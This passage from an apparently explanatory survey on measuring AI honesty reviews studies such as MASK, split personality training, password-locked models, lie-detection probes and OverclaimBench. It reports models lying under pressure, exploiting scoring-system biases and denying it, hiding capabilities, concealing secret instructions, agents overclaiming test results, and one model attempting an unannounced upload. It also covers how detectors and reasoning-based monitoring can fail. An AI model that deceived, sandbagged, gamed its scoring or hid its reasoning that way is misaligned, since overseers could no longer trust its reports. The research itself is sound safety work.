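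This is a fairly easy test of generalisation. During training, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it whenever s was below 1, so the model had seen evaluators that favoured the truth and only had to continue the pattern. One-digit sums are also easy for people to check, so the experiment did not involve knowledge that the evaluator lacked.

In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted texts, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it to write for an unbiased evaluator. An AI judge rated 64.8 per cent of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without labels. The original model, before the slanted training, scored 82.0 per cent, so the labels prevented a little under half of the decline. The researchers present both experiments as proofs of concept.

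The ambiguity behind Theorem 5.2 also remains in evaluation-conditioned training. A model might interpret "ideal evaluator" as one that is always right or as the most careful human imaginable. Both interpretations could fit all the training examples but lead to different answers about a fault that no human could find.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal states instead. They train an "honest persona" in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The main model answers with the adapter off, so training the persona cannot change its answers. The developers then switch the adapter on, and the persona reviews the answer with access to the internal states behind it.

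They tested the method on an open-source replication of a model that the AI company Anthropic had designed for practising audits. The model was trained to exploit invented biases in the system that scored its answers, and to deny doing so. Half of the test responses exploited such a bias.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses detected | Clean responses cleared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the persona | 0% | 100% | 50% |
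| An ordinary version of the same model | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The honest persona (best version) | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

In their abstract, Dietz and colleagues contrast the persona's 96 per cent with a figure near 0 per cent for earlier methods. But the 96 per cent is an average over both kinds of response, and the model's blanket denial scores 50 per cent on that measure. The ordinary model is a more informative comparison, because it could read the responses but did not know about the invented biases.

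The worry behind Theorem 5.2 applies here because the persona learned from reviews written by another AI model, so imitating that reviewer would have been a good strategy in training. But the persona often named the invented biases, which the reviewer didn't know about. In one review, the persona explained that the response mentioned a country's population because the scoring system favoured such details. Dietz and colleagues also trained a second version on data from which they had removed all topics related to exploiting the scoring system, and it did equally well on average.

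The evidence is still limited. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once, and for each they reported the best result from two to four instructions. They could score the persona's reviews because the biases were planted and the researchers knew which responses exploited them. Developers can't check a system's answers this way when they ask it about something that nobody else knows.

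## Can honesty be told apart from accuracy in real AI systems?

Researchers can test whether an AI system's answer is truthful by comparing it with the facts, but to test whether it is honest, they need to know the system's best guess. They can't observe that guess directly, so they have to infer it from evidence such as the system's answers to other questions, its internal calculations or the text it writes while reasoning.

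A measurement of a model's honesty can be worthless if researchers infer its beliefs poorly. Suppose a model gives 30 false answers to 100 questions. Researchers who assume that a capable model knows every answer will count all 30 as lies, while those who take each answer to express the model's belief will count none. To separate lies from mistakes, they need evidence of belief that is independent of both the truth and the answer they are judging.

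### When does a language model have beliefs?

Some critics conclude that language models cannot believe anything because all they do is predict the next word of a text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal, here prediction, with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans keep track of the truth, at least about some things, because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise keep track of the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

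Bets can show what people believe. Someone who would rather get a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot receive the dollar and may not care about money. Developers can reward a model during training, but training changes the model and may change the beliefs they wanted to measure.

Researchers do have one advantage, which is that they can read and alter every number inside a model. They can therefore look for an internal pattern that marks sentences as true or false. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small separate program that receives the model's internal state, but not the sentence, and tries to work out whether the model takes the sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating such a pattern as a belief:

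| Standard | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The pattern is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. | It marks "Penguins can fly" as true. |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, and rewording a sentence does not change it. | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true. |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way in every subject. | It works for sentences about numbers but not for sentences about cities. |
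| Use | The model relies on it when it produces text. | Researchers reverse it, and the model's answers stay the same. |

A pattern can meet each standard to a different degree. The accuracy standard applies only to easy questions, much as an interpreter of an unknown language might start by asking whether it is raining. To illustrate the use standard, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that state.

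No single standard is enough to identify belief in a model. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe was accurate on sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. An earlier method by Burns and colleagues, which searched for a coherent pattern without labels, was also unreliable on negated sentences. Many properties other than belief are coherent, so a search for coherence alone can find the wrong one. The pattern for truth also seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. These experiments are several years old, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect that better tools may find a pattern that meets the standards.

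Even with better tools, researchers will be able to label only sentences whose truth they know, and on those sentences "true" coincides with "a careful person would judge this true". A probe trained on the labels might detect either property. The same ambiguity allows training to produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. If a model knows of a fault in some code that no engineer could find, a probe for the first property would show that the model believes the code is faulty, and a probe for the second would show that it believes the code is correct. Researchers using the two probes would then reach opposite conclusions about the model's honesty.

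### Sentences marked true or a model of the world

A probe tests for beliefs one sentence at a time, whereas Friedl and colleagues represent all of an agent's beliefs as a single causal model, M^A. Their agents meet most of the four standards by assumption. M^A is coherent because every credence comes from the same probability distribution, and uniform because it covers every variable. Friedl and colleagues also assume that agents make optimal use of their models, which satisfies the standard of use. They do not assume that M^A is accurate, so an agent can be honest but mistaken.

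A language model may not have beliefs of this kind. Suppose a reliable probe finds a credence of 0.8 in "The sun was shining" and 0.7 in "The sun was not shining". No probability distribution allows both figures, so there is no M^A from which to calculate a best guess, and the definition of honesty does not apply. If the inconsistency appears only in odd wordings, we could still treat the model as having an approximate belief. This is presumably why Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree.

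To judge whether one answer is honest, researchers only need to know which value the agent considers most likely, not its whole causal model. Two agents can disagree about whether sunshine warms the air and still have the same best guess about the sky at noon. A crude measure of belief can therefore be good enough for a single answer. Judging whether an *agent* is honest is much harder, because its best guesses may change under a distributional shift, and how they change depends on its causal model.

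### Comparing answers with and without pressure

Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark to work without looking inside a model. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie. The benchmark has 1,500 prompts that people wrote to tempt models into false statements about checkable facts. In one, the model plays a worker on Joe Biden's re-election campaign, and a voter asks whether Biden kept his promise to cancel 10,000 dollars of student debt per person. The test has four steps:

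1. The researchers give the model the prompt with the pressure and record its answer.
2. They ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model converts each reply into a definite value, or notes that it contains none.
4. A program compares the values. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the consistent neutral answer. The neutral answer counts as accurate if it matches the truth.

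If a model avoids the question under pressure or answers the neutral questions inconsistently, Ren and colleagues count neither a lie nor an honest answer. (One group of prompts states the relevant facts, so it needs no neutral questions.) The following are some of their results, in per cent:

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
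| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 25.7 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7 | 33.4 | 38.9 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates do not describe current systems. But the rates do show that honesty and accuracy can vary separately. Grok 2 and the largest Llama model were almost equally accurate, yet Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only 2 percentage points more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gave honest answers 20 points more often. A test with only neutral questions would have missed both differences in honesty.

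The figures also imply that many of the lies did not come from ignorance. Grok 2 lied on 63.0 per cent of prompts and had a correct belief on 72.5 per cent. If both percentages refer to the same set of prompts, then on at least 35.5 per cent of them Grok 2 must have lied about something it answered correctly when asked neutrally.

#### Do larger models lie more?

Ren and colleagues found that, among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but seemed to lie more often. Training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and a correlation of −0.60 with honesty, measured as the share of prompts on which a model did not lie.

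Part of the second result comes from the counting method. A model with no settled belief cannot lie under this test, so ignorance improves its score. Llama 3.2 1B lied on only 13.1 per cent of prompts, but it gave a clearly honest or dishonest answer on only 27 per cent. Lies made up 49 per cent of those clear answers, compared with 67 per cent of GPT-4o's. The gap between the two models remains but is much smaller.

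Ren and colleagues made a similar correction by removing the cases in which a model had no belief, and the negative correlation weakened. When they also used a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying on a prompt if it lies in any of ten attempts, there was no correlation. The evidence that larger models were less honest is therefore weaker than the evidence that they were not more honest.

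The ten attempts also show that the lies were not random slips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6 per cent of prompts in a single attempt. If it had the same chance of lying on every prompt and every attempt, it would have lied at least once in ten attempts on

1 − (1 − 0.266)¹⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

of prompts. The actual figure was 42.1 per cent, so some prompts led it to lie repeatedly and others hardly ever did. Averages of this kind depend heavily on which prompts a benchmark contains.

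The automatic scoring is also imperfect. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with its verdicts on lying in 86.4 per cent of cases. A gap of one or two percentage points between models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

### Is a neutral answer the model's best guess?

In the formal model, a prompt is part of the agent's observation. Let o_p be the observation with pressure and o_n the neutral one. The honest answer under pressure is the most likely value according to Pr^A(Y | o_p), but the researchers see only what the model *answers* after o_n. To use this answer as the model's belief, they need two assumptions:

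- The pressure gives the model no information that would change its best guess.
- The model answers the neutral question honestly.

The test's design makes the first assumption more plausible. For example, Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that mention new evidence, because such evidence could reasonably change a model's beliefs. The second assumption is harder to defend, because it presupposes honesty, which is what the test is meant to measure. It is plausible for plain factual questions where the model has no reason to give a false answer. But if a model has learned to repeat a popular misconception that it considers false, it will do so in both settings, and MASK would then record the answer as an honest mistake.

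The test also cannot distinguish an honest agent from an evaluation simulator. People can verify the answer to every MASK question, so a simulator would give the correct answer when asked neutrally. It might also do so under pressure if it expected the evaluator to reward that. A perfect score would show that a model gives the same answers under pressure, but not that it would report facts its developers cannot check.

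Uncertain beliefs cause a different problem. Recall the agent with credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in three temperatures, and suppose it answers at random in proportion to these credences. The probability that it gives the same answer three times is

0.40³ + 0.35³ + 0.25³ ≈ 0.12

The test would find no belief about 88 per cent of the time, and in those cases nothing the agent said under pressure would count as a lie. By Friedl and colleagues' definition, the agent still has a best guess, 10 °C, and saying "30" would be dishonest. MASK therefore measures honesty only about firmly held beliefs.

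Someone might also object that a model playing a campaign worker is acting a part. Ren and colleagues excluded openly fictional scenarios, but many of their prompts still assign a role. The formal definition makes no exception for roles, whereas the "honesty bug" definition by Xiao and colleagues does. As a check, Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o whether it had told the truth, using wording meant to take it out of its role. Its replies matched their verdicts in 83.6 per cent of the cases with a clearly honest or dishonest answer. These replies come from the same model, so they do not prove what it believed, but the agreement would be surprising if the neutral answers were unrelated to a stable belief.

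### Models that hide something the researchers know

Another approach is to study models whose knowledge the researchers can establish in advance. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested Anthropic's Claude models in five settings:

| Setting | What the model misreports | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | a fact that its role gives it a reason to deny | It states the fact when the pressure is gone. |
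| Harm Pressure | the answer to a multiple-choice question from a user with harmful plans | It answers correctly when the prompt does not mention such plans. |
| Password Lock | the solution to a maths problem | It usually finds the solution when the prompt contains a password. |
| Secret Side Constraint | an instruction written in code | It obeys such instructions in other conversations. |
| Auditing game | its habit of exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers | Some unusual prompts lead it to describe the habit. |

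The first two settings use the ordinary Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other three use models given extra training to lie about something or conceal it.

The coded instructions provide the best evidence of belief. The model writes in the style that the code demands, so it must have understood the code, yet it denies knowing of any secret instruction. The researchers infer its knowledge from how it uses the instruction, as Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth standard suggests, rather than from another answer to the same question. An outsider who could not read the code could not tell that the denial was false.

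Wang and colleagues call any statement that the model believes to be false a lie, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. This includes cases where the model generally knows the statement is false but is momentarily confused. Their definition is close to the formal definition of a dishonest answer, which also counts even miscalculations as dishonest, but theirs leaves out answers that the model merely considers less likely than some alternative.

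#### Making the models more honest

The researchers avoided using correct answers or labelled lies from the five settings, because developers would have neither when a model knows more than they do. Their most successful training method used unrelated conversations in which a prompt encouraged deception and the model replied honestly. For instance, a car-repair assistant told to play down safety problems admits that it has those instructions. This training raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 per cent. Adding a prompt that introduced an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65 per cent.

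Wang and colleagues selected the Harm Pressure questions so that the model got all of them wrong when the user had harmful plans, which makes its honesty rate there zero by construction. The starting figure therefore doesn't estimate how often Claude normally tells the truth. The improvement varied between settings. The best combination reached about 80 per cent or more in three of them, but on the maths problems it recovered only 58 per cent of the unlocked model's performance. The auditing game was the hardest, with honesty training reaching 36 per cent and prompting alone 10 per cent.

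This improvement is some of the clearest evidence that false answers from real models can be dishonest. The training conversations contained nothing about the test questions, so models that began answering correctly afterward must already have known the answers. Training on other material, such as computer code or ordinary web text, had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement was not simply due to extra training erasing a fragile habit of lying.

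#### Detecting the lies

Wang and colleagues also tested ways to detect lies after the fact. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

The simplest method was to show the model one of its own conversations and ask whether the conversation contained false statements. This averaged 0.82, although three of the five models had been trained to lie or conceal. First training the model to be honest, and using the "honest-only" prompt, raised the average to 0.88. Adding a vector for "honesty" to the model's internal state, a technique called *steering*, achieved only 0.54.

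Probes also did worse than expected. In an earlier study of a Llama model, a probe trained on one kind of lie and tested on another scored 0.96. In a similar experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Wang and colleagues' probe scored 0.70, and 0.82 after they changed which part of the response it read. Their probes did badly on lies from the auditing game. They caution that more work on these methods might have improved the results. Still, the failures fit Herrmann and Levinstein's worry that a pattern found in one kind of sentence may not indicate belief in another.

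Even the better detectors would be hard to rely on in everyday use. On ordinary requests, most of them flagged about 5 per cent of the model's answers. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, and that a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 honest answers. It would flag 585 answers, of which only about 15 per cent would be lies. Someone would have to check the flagged answers to find the lies, and for the questions that matter most, checking may be impossible.

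#### Two beliefs or one lie?

The password-locked model shows how uncertain the label "lie" can be. Without the password, it gives wrong solutions in nearly every context, so perhaps it believes them. Wang and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they report that the model can often tell its wrong solutions from correct ones when it sees them quoted, even without the password (an AUROC of 0.87). They also let the model write the user's next message. The imagined user called the solution wrong in 77 per cent of cases where it was wrong, but also in 40 per cent of cases where it was correct, so this second test is weak evidence that the model disbelieves its wrong solutions.

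They also consider the possibility that the model has different beliefs in different contexts, and that neither set is the real one. In the formal definition, the password is part of the model's observation, but it carries no information about prime numbers, so in a coherent subjective model it should not affect the credence in any solution. If it does, no single reasonable M^A describes the system. Researchers would then have to decide whether the model is dishonest without the password, or is honest in both contexts but has different beliefs in each.

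Wang and colleagues treat a falsehood as a genuine error if the model behaves as if it believed it across many different contexts. By that test, a model that told the same lie everywhere, and acted accordingly, would count as sincerely mistaken. Training their models to lie about something did not reliably make them defend the lie when asked to assess it in another context, which made them easier to catch. But the researchers made little effort to create a model that lied consistently, so this result is only limited reassurance about a system that has learned to.

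### False reports from agents

An AI agent that uses tools leaves a record of its actions, which makes false reports easier to catch. If it says that a program passed all its tests and the log shows a failure, the report is false. The log alone doesn't show that the report is dishonest, because the agent may have overlooked the failure or lost track of it during a long task. The benchmark OverclaimBench (Xiao et al., 2026) compares agents' reports with such records. These comparisons measure truthfulness, but they need further evidence to measure honesty.

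Xiao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of further evidence. *Direct evidence* is the reasoning text that the model writes while it works. If the model mentions the failed test there, its later false report is probably dishonest. *Indirect evidence* includes the model's answers to later questions, but the model may have revised its judgment since the report. For example, an agent that admits to the failed test when asked may have noticed the failure only because of the question.

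Reasoning text is better direct evidence of a model's judgment at the time of its report than the answers to MASK's neutral questions, but the model also writes that text. Xiao and colleagues assume that it represents the model's judgment and warn that it may leave things out. They cite a report by the AI company Cohere in which a model tried to upload something to an outside address, although its reasoning text had described replying without using any tools. They also advise against training models on the same reasoning text that testers use to detect dishonesty, since this could teach models to hide their reasoning. Some companies publish only a summary of the reasoning text or nothing at all.

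Xiao and colleagues would record a result as "inconclusive" when the evidence is insufficient. They call for studies that report these cases separately, and they consider systematic honesty testing still underdeveloped in 2026. Leaving out the inconclusive cases could badly distort a result. Suppose an agent makes 100 false reports. Its reasoning text contradicts the report in 40 cases, contains the same mistake in 10, and cannot be read in 50. Testers who dropped the unreadable cases would conclude that 80 per cent of the false reports were dishonest. Even if the reasoning text is always faithful, the true share could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent.
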